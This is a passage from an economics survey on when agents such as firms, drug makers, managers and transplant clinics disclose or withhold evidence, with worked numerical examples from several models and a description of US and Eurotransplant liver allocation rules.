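Herresthal's agent is a company with a product already on the market, such as a drug. The company wants to withdraw the product if it is dangerous enough, but it has a lower safety standard than the regulator, the principal. The company can test for free until a deadline, and it may stop early if further tests could persuade the regulator that the product should be withdrawn while the company still wants to sell it.

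A one-test version shows the trade-off. Of 100 products, 80 are safe. The test proves that 60 percent of the safe products are safe and that 40 percent of the unsafe ones are unsafe. It is inconclusive for the rest. The regulator considers keeping an unsafe product three times as bad as withdrawing a safe one, while the company considers the two mistakes equally bad. After an inconclusive test, a product is safe with probability 0.73. The regulator requires a probability of 0.75 to keep a product, so she would withdraw it, but the company would keep it.

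| Rule | Unsafe products kept | Safe products withdrawn | Regulator's loss | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company may test, and results are public | 20 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| The company may test, and results are private | 12 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| The company must test, and results are public | 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

If results are public, the company does not test, because the regulator would remove the product after an inconclusive result. If results are private, the company tests and reports only proof of danger. When it reports nothing, the regulator becomes slightly more confident that the product is safe and lets it stay on the market. Both parties are better off than under public results, because the eight products the company withdraws are ones neither party wanted on the market.

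The company must also withhold proof of safety. If it published that proof, silence would mean that the test had been inconclusive, and the regulator would withdraw the product. Private results can also lead to an equilibrium in which the regulator withdraws the product after silence, and Herresthal finds that both parties then do only as well as under public results.

Secrecy helps the regulator only if she is initially willing to keep the product and the company's standard is far enough below hers. If the standards are close, the company would run the tests in public anyway, so secrecy only lets it hide results she would have acted on. When secrecy helps, she does even better if she sees the results some of the time. In the example, the company will test if the chance that she sees the result is at most 40 percent. At 40 percent, her loss falls from 36 to 34.4.

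This benefit disappears if the agent wants the same decision whatever the facts, as the clinic does in the liver model. No evidence could persuade him to give up, so he would not look for any for that reason. Secrecy can still help the principal with such an agent in other ways. Herresthal describes earlier work in which the agent chooses how accurate each test is. If his tests are secret, he picks a more accurate one to assure the principal that he would not bother to try again after a failure. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, considers a principal who must pay to check how good a test was. When testing is public, the agent picks a test that would barely persuade her, so checking it is not worth the cost and she ignores his evidence. When testing is private and costs are low, she can suspect that an agent who presents a poor test is hiding worse results,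 which gives him a reason to run a better one.

### A duty to disclose and a duty to produce

The regulator in the example did best when she could require the test. A duty to disclose would not have given her that power, because it applies only to evidence the agent already has, and he can comply by never looking. A deadline like OPTN's creates a duty to produce evidence, which applies whether or not he has looked. The table compares the two duties for a clinic whose patient may have recovered.

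| What the clinic does | Under a duty to disclose | Under a duty to produce a result by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| It does not test | It complies, and the patient keeps the old score | It misses the deadline, and the score falls |
| It tests and hides the recovery | It breaks the rule, but OPTN sees the same silence | It misses the deadline, and the score falls |
| It tests and reports the recovery | It complies, and the score falls | It complies, and the score falls |

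The principal can enforce a duty to produce evidence just by checking whether the result arrived. She doesn't have to find out what the agent knew, as she would with a duty to disclose.

A duty to produce can force the agent to run tests that are not worth their cost. If the duty applied to every house sale, the seller in the earlier example would have to spend 12 on a survey worth 10. The principal must also specify which test counts. If she asks only for one favorable result by Friday, the agent can run a noisy test three times before then, and her belief is again 0.67 rather than 0.8. She could instead ask for the result of the first test after her request, if she can verify which one that was.

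She also needs a penalty that she is willing to impose if the agent misses the date. Herresthal cites a consumer advocate's complaint about safety studies that the US drug regulator requests after approving a drug. The advocate said that if a company fails to carry out a study, the regulator's only sanction is to take the drug off the market, which would often be bad for public health.

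## When does an agent release evidence about a fixed fact?

An agent who must produce evidence by a deadline can choose when to release it before then. If the underlying fact never changes, the evidence will prove as much next month as it does today. The agent can still benefit from waiting to release favorable evidence, because of what he or the principal may learn in the meantime.

### Waiting for outside news

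In the model of Acharya and colleagues, investors don't know whether or when a firm has learned something about its own value. The manager's pay depends on the share price over time. Public news about market conditions will arrive later, and the manager can disclose his evidence before or after it.

Disclosure is irreversible, so a manager who waits keeps the option of deciding after public news arrives. If the news is very good, investors will raise their estimate of the silent firm, perhaps above the value he could prove, and he can stay silent. If the news is bad, he can still show his evidence.

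An extension of the uniform example from earlier sections shows this. A firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and with probability 0.75 the manager can prove it from the start. There are two dates, and he wants to maximize the sum of the share prices on those dates. Between the dates, an industry report comes out. For a firm of value v, it is good with probability v and bad otherwise. Once he has proved the value, the report no longer affects the share price.

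A manager whose firm is worth 0.36 would disclose if no report were coming, because silence would earn him only 0.33. If a report is coming, disclosing at the first date earns him 0.36 twice, or 0.72 in total. If he waits, he receives 0.34 at the first date. There is then a 36 percent chance of a good report, which raises the price of a silent firm to 0.54. If the report is bad, he discloses and receives 0.36. Waiting earns him 0.76 on average, so he waits.

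Let x be the value at which a manager is indifferent, S the price of a silent firm before the report, and G its price after a good report. Then

x − S = x(G − x)

The left side is what he loses at the first date by staying silent, and the right side is the chance of a good report times what he gains from one. Because S and G depend on x, we solve for all three together, which gives x = 0.39.

| Date | Price of a silent firm | Who discloses |
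|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.34 | Informed firms above 0.39 |
| After a good report | 0.54 | Nobody |
| After a bad report | 0.21 | Informed firms between 0.21 and 0.39 |

When the report is bad, 26 percent of the firms that are still silent disclose immediately. Their evidence is poor, but better than investors would now assume if they stayed silent. When the report is good, none of the silent firms disclose. An observer would therefore see several firms release weak results soon after bad market news and no similar burst after good news.

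Acharya and colleagues find that this clustering occurs only if firms can disclose before the outside news arrives. In the example, if no firm could disclose until the report was out, 54 percent would disclose after a good report and 47 percent after a bad one, because more firms have good evidence when the report is good. When firms can disclose early, the best ones do so before the report, and the rest have a reason to disclose only if the report is bad.

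The manager loses less by waiting as the report gets closer, because the lower price lasts for a shorter time. In the example, the threshold therefore rises toward 0.52. Acharya and colleagues find that there can even be a blackout before public news, during which no firm discloses voluntarily. This can happen only if the news could lift a silent firm's price above any value its manager could prove. In the example, a firm worth 0.9 would never wait, because even a good report raises a silent firm's price only to 0.54.

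The model also implies that large share-price moves should more often be upward in quiet periods, because the firms that disclose have good news, and more often downward when public news arrives. Individual shares should also follow the market more closely when it falls than when it rises. Researchers had already documented patterns like these, and the model was built partly to explain them, so they support it less strongly than a new prediction would have.

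Outside news can also come from other agents. Aghamolla and Guttman (2021), in *Strategic Timing of IPOs and Disclosure*, consider firms deciding when to first sell shares to the public. A firm may delay its offering to see how investors respond to its peers' offerings.

### Why later evidence can look better

Guttman and colleagues find that investors reward a manager for disclosing later when he may have more than one piece of evidence, even though a manager who discloses early seems less likely to be hiding something.

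The firm has a fixed value, and two noisy test results bear on it. In each of two periods, the manager learns each result he doesn't yet have with probability p. He can show one result, both or neither, but can't prove that he lacks a result. He cares equally about the share price in the two periods. The date on which he learns a result doesn't depend on the firm's value, so it seems irrelevant.

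Now compare two managers who have each shown the same single result, x, by the end of the second period. Early showed it in the first period and Late in the second. The final share price depends on x and on what investors believe about the other result, y. There are three possibilities:

- The manager never learned y. The date on which he showed x then says nothing about y.
- He learned y in the second period. Both managers would have shown it if it raised the final price, so the date again makes no difference.
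- He learned y in the first period. If he is Early, investors can infer only that y is too low to raise the final price. If he is Late and x is high, he probably did not have x yet, or he would have shown it. He had only y in the first period and chose to show nothing, so y must also have been too low to show on its own.

The last inference looks bad for Late, because any result he has been hiding since the first period must be very low. But it also means he is less likely to be hiding one.

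Suppose p is 0.5 and x is high enough for investors to think y is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 100. Suppose also that a manager with only one result in the first period shows it if it is above 46. The table gives investors' beliefs at the end of the second period if the manager has not shown y.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he is hiding y | 50% | 36% |
| Average y if he is hiding it | 50 | 48 |
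| Average y if he never learned it | 70 | 70 |
| Investors' estimate of y | 60 | 62 |

The difference comes from managers who learned in the first period that y was, say, 55. Those who also had x showed x and hid y, so they are in Early's group and lower its average. Those who did not have x showed y at once, so Late's group is missing some managers with below-average results.

The effect is small in this example and can disappear. Guttman and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium, investors read late disclosure at least as favorably as early disclosure. *Online Appendix (a Threshold Equilibrium): Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2013) shows that, in an equilibrium where managers disclose results above a threshold, investors read late disclosure strictly more favorably when x is high enough. The proof that such an equilibrium exists requires p below 0.77 and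 some other conditions.

Early's price also falls over time if he shows nothing more. In the example, investors estimate y at 65 at the end of the first period. They lower their estimate to 60 by the end of the second, because he has had more time to learn y and still hasn't shown it.

Not all managers with good evidence wait, because silence lowers the first-period price. A manager who waits accepts that lower price in exchange for the more favorable reading later. He may also learn a better second result and show only that one.

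### Scrutiny before a deadline

So far the principal could verify the evidence as soon as she saw it, but sometimes she needs time. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) studies an agent who wants the principal to hold a favorable belief at a fixed deadline. The main example is an opposition party that wants voters to think the president is unfit for office. The party may obtain damaging material at a random date, and only it knows whether the resulting scandal would be real or fake. Releasing the material starts a public debate from which voters gradually learn whether the scandal is real.

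A party releasing a real scandal gains from a long debate, but a longer debate makes a fake scandal more likely to be exposed. If both kinds were released at the same times, voters would learn nothing from the date, and a party with a fake scandal would do better to wait. Fake scandals must therefore come later on average, so voters must trust early ones more. That extra trust can offset the greater risk of exposure for a party that releases a fake scandal early.

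The model gives exact figures in the version where fake scandals can be exposed but real ones can't be proved. As an example, say the campaign lasts one year and voters initially put the probability that the president is unfit at 0.5. The party has a 63 percent chance of obtaining material before the vote, and a fake scandal takes half a year to expose on average. The formulas of Gratton and colleagues then give these values.

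| Weeks before the vote | Belief that the president is unfit, on release | Chance that a fake scandal is exposed before the vote | Belief at the vote if it is not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 79% | 1.00 |
| 26 | 0.81 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 13 | 0.43 | 39% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 14% | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0% | 0.34 |

A party with a fake scandal does equally well releasing it at any date in the last 28 weeks. With 13 weeks left, the scandal has a 61 percent chance of surviving and then produces a belief of 0.56. This gives an average belief of 0.34, the same as if the party never released it. Before the last 28 weeks, voters would believe the scandal completely, but the risk of exposure is too high, so only real scandals appear then. A party that obtains fake material releases it less than half the time.

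Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction on scandals during the first terms of five US presidents between 1977 and 2008, all of whom ran for reelection. They dated each scandal by its first mention in the *Washington Post* and used later reporting, court decisions and books to classify it as real or fake. Most of the fake scandals appeared in the last quarter before the election, while the real ones were scattered across the term.

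There were only 15 scandals, however. Over the whole term, the test of whether real and fake scandals had the same timing gave a p-value of 0.114, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the last 60 weeks, which contained 10 scandals, the p-value was 0.003. This stronger result depends on treating 60 weeks as the length of the campaign and on judging correctly, years later, which scandals were real.

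Their other test used US share offerings from 1983 to 2016. A shorter gap between announcing an offering and the first day of trading gives investors less time to examine the firm's prospects, so the model predicts that firms with worse prospects will choose shorter gaps. Gratton and colleagues counted a firm as good if its shares later outperformed the market and bad if they did not.

| Period used to judge the firm | Offerings | p-value for "good and bad firms choose the same gaps" | p-value for "the proportion of good firms rises steadily with the gap" |
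|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 529 | 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| 5 years | 403 | Below 0.001 | 0.361 |

A low value counts against the statement at the top of its column. The five-year results fit the model, since they reject equal gaps but not the predicted pattern. The three-year results reject both. Neither set of results shows that firms chose short gaps to avoid scrutiny. Gratton and colleagues acknowledge that bad firms may simply need money sooner.

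### When the principal chooses when to act

Unlike an election, which has a fixed date, a drug recall can happen whenever the regulator chooses, so the drug's maker may want to persuade her to wait. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020), the agent can only choose what to test and when, and he cannot hide what he learns. Neither he nor the principal can commit to future actions.

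An agent who promises future evidence can give the principal a reason to wait. Whether she believes him depends on how far his interests differ from hers, which Orlov and colleagues call his bias. A two-period example shows the effect of this bias.

Of 100 drugs on the market, 40 are harmful, but nobody knows which. A safe drug brings the public a benefit of 1 in each period. A harmful one does damage of 2 in the first period and 4 in the second, because more patients take it by then. A recall is permanent. Without tests, keeping all the drugs for the first period would produce a benefit of 60 and damage of 80, so the regulator would recall them all immediately.

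Suppose first that the bias is small. A harmful drug is profitable in the first period, but in the second it would cost the company more in lawsuits than it earned. The company will then want to find and withdraw the harmful drugs, so the regulator can believe its promise to test everything in the second period. By waiting, the regulator loses 20 in the first period and gains 60 in the second, which is better for her than recalling everything now. The company also gets the delay it wants.

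Now suppose the bias is large, so that the company profits from every drug in both periods. In the second period, it will reveal only as much as it must to prevent a general recall. The regulator foresees this and will not wait for a full test, so the company must give her some evidence now. It runs a weak test that exposes 10 of the harmful drugs, leaving 60 safe and 30 harmful. The expected benefit and damage of the remaining drugs are now both 60, so she has just enough reason not to recall them. In the second period, when harmful drugs do more damage, the company exposes another 15 to prevent a recall again. Orlov and colleagues call this gradual release "pipetting".

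If the company could commit in advance, it would prefer to run no test in the first period and expose 30 harmful drugs in the second. But once the regulator had waited, exposing 25 would be enough to stop a general recall, so she can't rely on a promise to expose 30.

| Case | Drugs on sale in period 1 | Drugs on sale in period 2 | Net benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
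| Small bias | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Large bias | 90 | 75 | 0 |
| Large bias, with a binding promise | 100 | 70 | 0 |

When the bias is large, the regulator receives true evidence in both periods but is no better off than if she had recalled everything at the start. Each test leaves her indifferent about recalling the remaining drugs, so all the gain from testing goes to the company.

In the full model of Orlov and colleagues, time is continuous and public news about the risk keeps arriving, but whether the drug is harmful stays fixed. The size of the conflict depends on the regulator's belief as well as on the parties' interests. If she thinks a drug is probably harmful, she is unwilling to wait for a full test, and the company pipettes evidence. Each time a weak test fails to show harm, she becomes less worried. Eventually she may be willing to wait until the company's preferred date for a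 full test, so a large conflict can become small. She is willing to wait at higher levels of concern if the parties' interests are closer or if a full test is more informative.

The value of a binding promise may also help explain why drug companies hand trials over to contract research organizations. Orlov and colleagues predict that these trials will be more informative than the companies' own but significantly delayed. They offer only anecdotal evidence for the model's account of drug trials and recalls.

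The result changes if the agent wants the principal to act sooner than she would like. Suppose a product manager wants an early launch, and the executive would approve it today based on what she already knows. The manager would like to say nothing, but the executive expects that if the market weakened and she hesitated, he would try to win her over with a new study, so she waits for it. He can't convince her that he will stay quiet, so he reveals everything immediately to end the delay. He may end up worse off than if he had been unable to produce evidence.

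### What an observer would see

| Reason for delay | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Public news may make silence more profitable than disclosure | Weak results from several firms soon after bad public news, and fewer disclosures after good news |
| The agent may learn a better result, and a late result looks better | The same single result supports a higher final price if it comes later |
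| Early claims face longer scrutiny | Claims that will not hold up come closer to the deadline, and people trust late claims less |
| The principal may wait for evidence | A delayed but decisive test if the bias is small, and a series of weak tests if it is large |

The models seem to disagree about whether late evidence should look better or worse. In the model of Guttman and colleagues, investors do not doubt the evidence once they see it, and they use its date only to judge what else the manager may be hiding. In the model of Gratton and colleagues, the audience doubts the released material itself. A late laboratory result might therefore raise the principal's estimate, while a late accusation might lower it.

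It is hard to tell from a single late disclosure why it came late. A company that publishes poor results just after an industry slump may have been waiting for outside news, or it may have received the results that week. The date it received them would help settle this, but investors usually don't see it. A pattern across many firms is more informative. If companies received results at random times and published them at once, poor results would not bunch up after public news unless that news changed what the companies were learning.

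A delayed, decisive drug test is also ambiguous, because the company could have a small bias, or a large bias and a binding promise. The company's response to a bad result can help distinguish the two cases. A company with a small bias will withdraw the drug itself, while one with a large bias will leave the regulator to order the recall.

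## What changes when the facts move and evidence grows old?

Evidence about a changing fact becomes weaker with age, so an agent wants good evidence to look fresh and bad evidence to look old. Kolb and Zhou compare how he behaves with and without timestamps, which are verifiable dates showing when evidence was generated. Medical tests and audit reports usually have timestamps, but a news outlet can pass off an old photograph as current. In their model, timestamps would make no difference if the fact were fixed, because the agent would show good evidence at once and never show bad evidence.

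### How evidence ages

Suppose demand for a company's product is either strong (state 1) or weak (state 0), and neither the founder nor an investor can observe it directly. At a random date, the founder receives a market study that reveals demand on that date. He receives only one study, and he can show it immediately, later or never. At every moment he earns an amount equal to the probability the investor currently assigns to strong demand. He discounts future earnings at a rate r, so a high r means he is impatient. Neither party can commit to anything.

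As before, λ₁ is the rate of switching from the good state to the bad one, and λ₀ is the rate of switching back. Write m for the long-run level of the investor's belief, λ₀/(λ₀ + λ₁). If she sees a study that is a years old and found strong demand, her belief is

m + (1 − m)e^(−(λ₀ + λ₁)a)

If the study found weak demand, her belief is

m − m·e^(−(λ₀ + λ₁)a)

If both rates are 0.5 per year, m is 0.5 and each spell of strong or weak demand lasts two years on average.

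| Age of the study (years) | Belief if it found strong demand | Belief if it found weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

### When the evidence has a date

A founder whose study found strong demand and bears its date gains nothing by waiting to show it. If he shows it on the day it arrives, the investor's belief jumps to 1 and falls to 0.68 over the next year. If he waits a year, she can see that the study is a year old, so her belief is 0.68, and from then on it is the same as if he had shown the study immediately. Waiting only lowers her belief during that year, because he has shown her nothing.

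A founder with bad evidence should wait before showing it, but not forever. Suppose the investor's initial belief is 0.5 and studies arrive at a rate of 0.5 per year. The investor knows the founder would show good evidence at once, so his silence means either that he has no study or that he is hiding a bad one. The table shows the case of a founder who received a bad study on the first day.

| Years since the start | Belief if he has stayed silent | Belief if he shows the study |
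|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 1.76 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

He shows the study after 1.76 years, when it no longer lowers her belief. His patience doesn't affect this date, because silence is better for him at every moment before it and disclosure is better at every moment after it.

Showing an old bad study can help the founder. While he stays silent, the investor suspects that he is hiding a recent bad study, which keeps her belief at 0.41. With these numbers, 41 percent of founders who are still silent after 1.76 years are hiding one. Showing the old study proves that he has no newer one, because he can receive only one study, and her belief then recovers toward 0.5.

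The wait is the same for every bad study here because the investor's initial belief equals the long-run level. If she starts more optimistic than that, silence becomes less valuable over time, so founders hold later bad studies for a shorter time. If she starts more pessimistic, they hold them longer. If weak demand is permanent, a bad study never becomes less damaging, so founders never show it.

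### When good evidence has no date

Without a date, the investor has to guess how old a study is. Suppose she expects the founder to show good evidence at once, and so treats any good study as brand new. A founder who receives one on the first day could wait for a short time ε before showing it. Her initial belief is μ₀, so he loses about (1 − μ₀)ε while he waits. Afterwards, her belief is higher than it would have been, because it started falling from 1 a little later. The difference is λ₁ε at first and then fades. Discounted, it is worth λ₁ε/(λ₀ + λ₁ + r) in total. Waiting therefore pays if

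μ₀ > (λ₀ + r)/(λ₀ + λ₁ + r)

With both switching rates at 0.5, the right side is 0.55 for a patient founder (r = 0.1), 0.67 for one with r = 0.5, and 0.92 for a very impatient one (r = 5). So a patient founder whom the investor already thinks well of is the most tempted to hold back good news, because he loses little by staying silent.

When this condition holds, immediate disclosure can't be an equilibrium. Some founders hold back good evidence, and the investor must account for a stock of hidden studies of different ages. Kolb and Zhou work out how this stock changes when weak demand is permanent, so founders have no reason to show bad evidence. In the equilibrium they focus on, founders first stockpile good evidence, then release it gradually at random, and finally show any new evidence immediately.

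The next table uses the values from their illustration. Strong demand ends at a rate of 0.5 per year, studies arrive at a rate of 2 per year, r is 0.5 and the initial belief is 0.95. The last column shows what the investor would believe after silence if studies had dates.

| Years since the start | Silent founders who are hiding good evidence | Belief after silence | Belief when a founder shows good evidence | Belief after silence, with dates |
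|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.56 (release begins) | 57% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 22% | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 1.50 | 3% | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 1.82 (stock is empty) | 0% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

For the first 0.56 years, no founder shows a study. The founders can't then all release their accumulated studies at once. If they did, the investor would receive studies of many different ages and raise her belief only to 0.84. If one founder waited another day, the investor would think his study had just arrived, and her belief in him would be close to 1. Each founder would therefore rather wait, so the mass release would not happen. This argument assumes that once the investor thinks the old studies have all been released, she takes any later study to be new.

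A founder also can't withhold a good study forever. If he never showed it, he would eventually face a lower belief than even the oldest good study could produce.

During the gradual release, every founder with good evidence is indifferent between showing it now and waiting. As the belief about silent founders falls, waiting hurts a founder more, so he will wait only if he expects his study to be more convincing later. It will be, because the release speeds up and the studies still hidden are increasingly recent. By the time the stock of hidden studies runs out, silence is so damaging that founders show new evidence immediately.

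Not every case has all three phases. If the investor expects immediate disclosure, a study shown shortly after the start looks brand new. If she expects stockpiling, she thinks it is on average half as old as it could be, so the founder gains only half as much by waiting. This gives two thresholds for the initial belief:

- At or below r/(r + λ₁), founders show good evidence immediately from the start.
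- Above (r + λ₁/2)/(r + λ₁), they begin by stockpiling it.

Between the two thresholds, a founder would wait if the investor expected no delay but not if the investor expected everyone to delay, so random release begins at once. The table gives the thresholds when λ₁ is 0.5.

| Discount rate r | Immediate disclosure at or below | Stockpiling above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
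| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In one of the other equilibria, founders release the oldest evidence first, so the investor can work out each study's date from the order. The delay remains, and when the initial belief is high, the stock takes longer to clear than under random release. Kolb and Zhou think random release is more plausible because a founder's gain from disclosing doesn't depend on his study's true age, so he has no particular reason to follow the order.

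### When bad evidence has no date

Now suppose that weak demand can recover. With a dated study, the founder could wait until disclosing it no longer hurt him. Without a date, he can't prove that a bad study is old, so the investor averages over the ages it might have. If founders time their disclosures without regard to the study's age, showing a bad study always lowers her belief at first. The only benefit comes later, when she stops suspecting him of hiding something, and an impatient founder gives that benefit little weight. Kolb and Zhou show that, in equilibria where the founder discloses good evidence at once, he can hide bad evidence for an arbitrarily long time if r is high enough.

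Bad evidence can't come out continuously. If founders showed every bad study on arrival, the investor would treat each one as new, and her belief would drop to zero on seeing one. She would also take silence to mean that no study had arrived, so she wouldn't suspect a silent founder of hiding one. A founder with a bad study would then do better to hide it.

Bad studies can come out in bursts, because hidden studies age between bursts. Kolb and Zhou plot an example in which both switching rates are 1 per year, studies arrive at a rate of 10 per year, r is 5, and founders release bad studies every 0.4 years. The table compares the two choices a founder has when holding a bad study on a release date.

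| Years after the release date | Belief if he showed the study | Belief if he stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Just before 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Silence looks much better on the day itself, because the investor assumes that anyone with a bad study has just shown it. But her suspicion soon returns, since at this arrival rate a founder with good news would probably have received it and shown it within weeks. Over the whole cycle, disclosure is worth only slightly more than silence to a founder with a bad study. If the bursts came much closer together, the hidden studies would have too little time to age, and he would stay silent.

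The founder may also never show bad evidence, depending on how the investor would react to a bad study she didn't expect to see. If she would assume the study was brand new, a sufficiently impatient founder never shows it. If she would average over all the dates on which it could have arrived, its average age grows over time, and eventually he does better to show it. The model doesn't determine which reaction is right.

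### What a date is worth to the principal

With timestamps, the principal learns how old the evidence is and often gets it sooner. In the stockpiling example, an investor who could see dates would learn of a good study the day it arrived, while one who couldn't would hear nothing for almost seven months. At the end of those months, the investor's average squared error would be 0.18 with dates and 0.20 without. The gain is modest because her initial belief of 0.95 was already informative.

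The principal is also better off with timestamps in the other cases, but Kolb and Zhou establish that the burst equilibrium is worse for the principal only if the agent is impatient enough.

A rule requiring the agent to date evidence does not lower the agent's earnings on average, provided that dating is free, because the principal's beliefs are right on average with or without the rule. It only shifts earnings between agents who turn out to have good evidence and those who turn out to have bad.

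But putting a date on evidence doesn't make the agent disclose bad evidence quickly. In the earlier example, the founder still holds it for 1.76 years, and a principal who wants it sooner has to request it. The model also leaves out the agent's choice of when to test. Agents keep that choice even when a rule requires dates, as in the liver case.

The assumption that evidence arrives only once matters more for bad evidence than for good. Kolb and Zhou show that the founder still discloses undated good evidence late if he can receive several pieces, at least when the bad state is permanent. But an old bad study clears him of suspicion only because he can't have a newer one. They conjecture that he would still disclose dated bad evidence eventually if the number of pieces were limited.

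### When the agent must disclose now or never

Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Disclosing a Random Walk*, reach an almost opposite conclusion about unfavorable evidence. In their model, a manager sometimes discloses it immediately, even though the share price would be higher that day if he stayed silent.

The value of his company follows a random walk, moving up or down by an unpredictable amount each period. Each period, he learns the current value with some probability, and he can disclose it only then. He cares about a weighted sum of the share prices over time.

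In one of the paper's examples, the company's value starts at 100 and there are two periods. The typical movement in value (one standard deviation) is 10, and the manager learns the value with probability 0.9. Solving the example gives these figures for the first period.

| What the manager cares about | Price if he is silent | He discloses values above |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first price | 91.0 | 91.0 |
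| Both prices equally | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| Only the second price | 91.6 | 87.5 |

A manager who cares equally about today's price and next period's price learns that the company is worth 90.7. Disclosing this makes today's price 0.3 lower than silence would, but investors will start the next period knowing what the company was worth. If he discloses nothing in that period, they will price it at 81.7. If he is silent in both periods, the price will be 78.8, because investors will allow for the chance that he was hiding something much worse. Counting the chance that he will have good news to disclose next period, he can expect next period's price to be 90.7 if he discloses today and 90.0 if he doesn't.

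This result depends on the ban on late disclosure. Kremer and colleagues note that with two periods, a manager who could disclose old information later might withhold anything that would bring a lower price than silence. He could still clear up investors' doubts later, without accepting a lower price today. They defend the ban by pointing out that US securities law requires companies to disclose important information promptly, so a late disclosure would be evidence of a violation.

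The kind of evidence also matters. If the manager could prove only how much the value had changed in the current period, and not its level, disclosing today would not settle doubts about earlier periods, so he would disclose only changes that raised today's price.

Refusing old evidence could backfire on a principal such as the investor in the example with dated studies. Suppose the founder had to show a bad study on arrival or never. If the investor expected him to hide it, he would do so however patient he was, because a new study that found weak demand would lower her belief to zero. The manager likewise hides very low values, though he reveals slightly disappointing ones. If the investor accepts old studies with dates, she at least sees the bad ones eventually.

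### When silence can lead to a penalty

In both of these models, the agent can hide bad evidence without risking a fine. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) adds that risk. In its model, a manager always knows whether the company's value is high or low. He can prove a high value only at a cost, but he can reveal a low one for free. If he hides a low value, it may come out anyway, and he may then have to pay a fine. One of the paper's examples is GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion in a case that included withheld information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia.

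Suppose the company is initially worth 1 and its value falls permanently to 0 at a rate of 0.5 per year. If the manager hides the fall, the news leaks at a rate of 0.3 per year, and he then faces an expected fine of 2. Hiding the fall therefore costs him 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 per year in expected fines, but he earns the share price while the news stays hidden. Suppose also that proving good news is so expensive that he never does it.

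At first the price is above 0.6 and he hides any bad news. Investors know this, so the price drifts down and reaches 0.6 after about 1.2 years. Hiding bad news and revealing it are then equally good for him, and he starts to reveal it at random, at a rate of 0.95 per year. The price stays at 0.6 until bad news comes out.

The manager can't always reveal bad news at that point. If he did, investors would take silence as proof that the company was sound and the price would jump to 1, so he would gain by hiding the news. If he discloses it at random instead, each day of silence is good news, just enough to offset the chance that the company's value has fallen since the day before.

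This is the reverse of the founder's case, where the investor expects good evidence to come out and so counts silence against him. In Marinovic and Varas's model, investors treat silence as a good sign because the fine makes them expect bad news to come out. The fine also removes the manager's reason to pay for proof of good news, since he can now convey some of it for free by staying silent. When the expected fine is high enough, he is better off than he would be without it.

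Penalties for hiding information could reduce disclosure in Dye's model because the buyers received the money. Marinovic and Varas leave the fine out of the share price, so it only makes hiding more expensive.

Two changes to the example delay bad news in different ways. If the company can recover, the manager lets the price fall below 0.6 before he reveals anything, because a recovery might spare him the disclosure. If the fine grows with the time he has hidden the news, he discloses a fixed period after the bad news arrives instead of at a random time. The founder with a dated study also waits a predictable time, but he is waiting for his evidence to become less damaging. The manager's bad news is permanent, so he discloses only once hiding it has become too expensive.

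## Does strategic timing occur in practice?

Liver allocation is a good place to look for strategic timing, because clinics can choose when to report and the national registry records their reports. But the registry doesn't show what a clinic knew while it stayed silent. Researchers who study companies or clinical trials have the same problem.

### How the liver rules work

The United States ranks most adults waiting for a liver by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score from 6 to 40 that rises with the risk of death. In the version that OPTN approved in 2022, the score depends on the patient's sex and five blood values. For a man whose sodium and albumin are normal, the formula reduces to

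MELD = 6 + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine)

Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. A man with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 scores 16. If an infection strains his kidneys and his creatinine doubles, his score rises to 24. If his kidneys recover, it returns to 16. A clinic that reports the rise at once but the fall three weeks later keeps him at the higher score for three extra weeks.

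Clinics must renew higher scores more often. According to Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, the sickest group's scores last seven days, and those of the other groups last a month, three months or a year. A clinic that updates a score before the deadline must take all the blood values within the same two days, so it can't combine a patient's worst creatinine result from Monday with their worst bilirubin result from Friday.

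If the clinic misses the deadline, the patient goes back to his previous lower score. He keeps it for up to as long as a score of that level normally lasts, minus the time he spent with the expired score. After that, or immediately if he never had a lower score, he drops to 6.

Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and several nearby countries, had a harsher rule while it used MELD. According to De Ferrante's *Revising MELD from calendar-time cross-sections with correction for selection bias*, a score was valid for at most a year, and for only seven days if it was above 25. Clinics could update a score at any time, but once it expired, it immediately counted as 6. Eurotransplant has used a different score since March 2025.

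The table compares the two rules for a patient whose score rose from 15 to 27 at his last report and who is now due for renewal.

| Patient's true score now | Score if the clinic reports | Score if it misses the US deadline | Score if it misses the Eurotransplant deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 6 |

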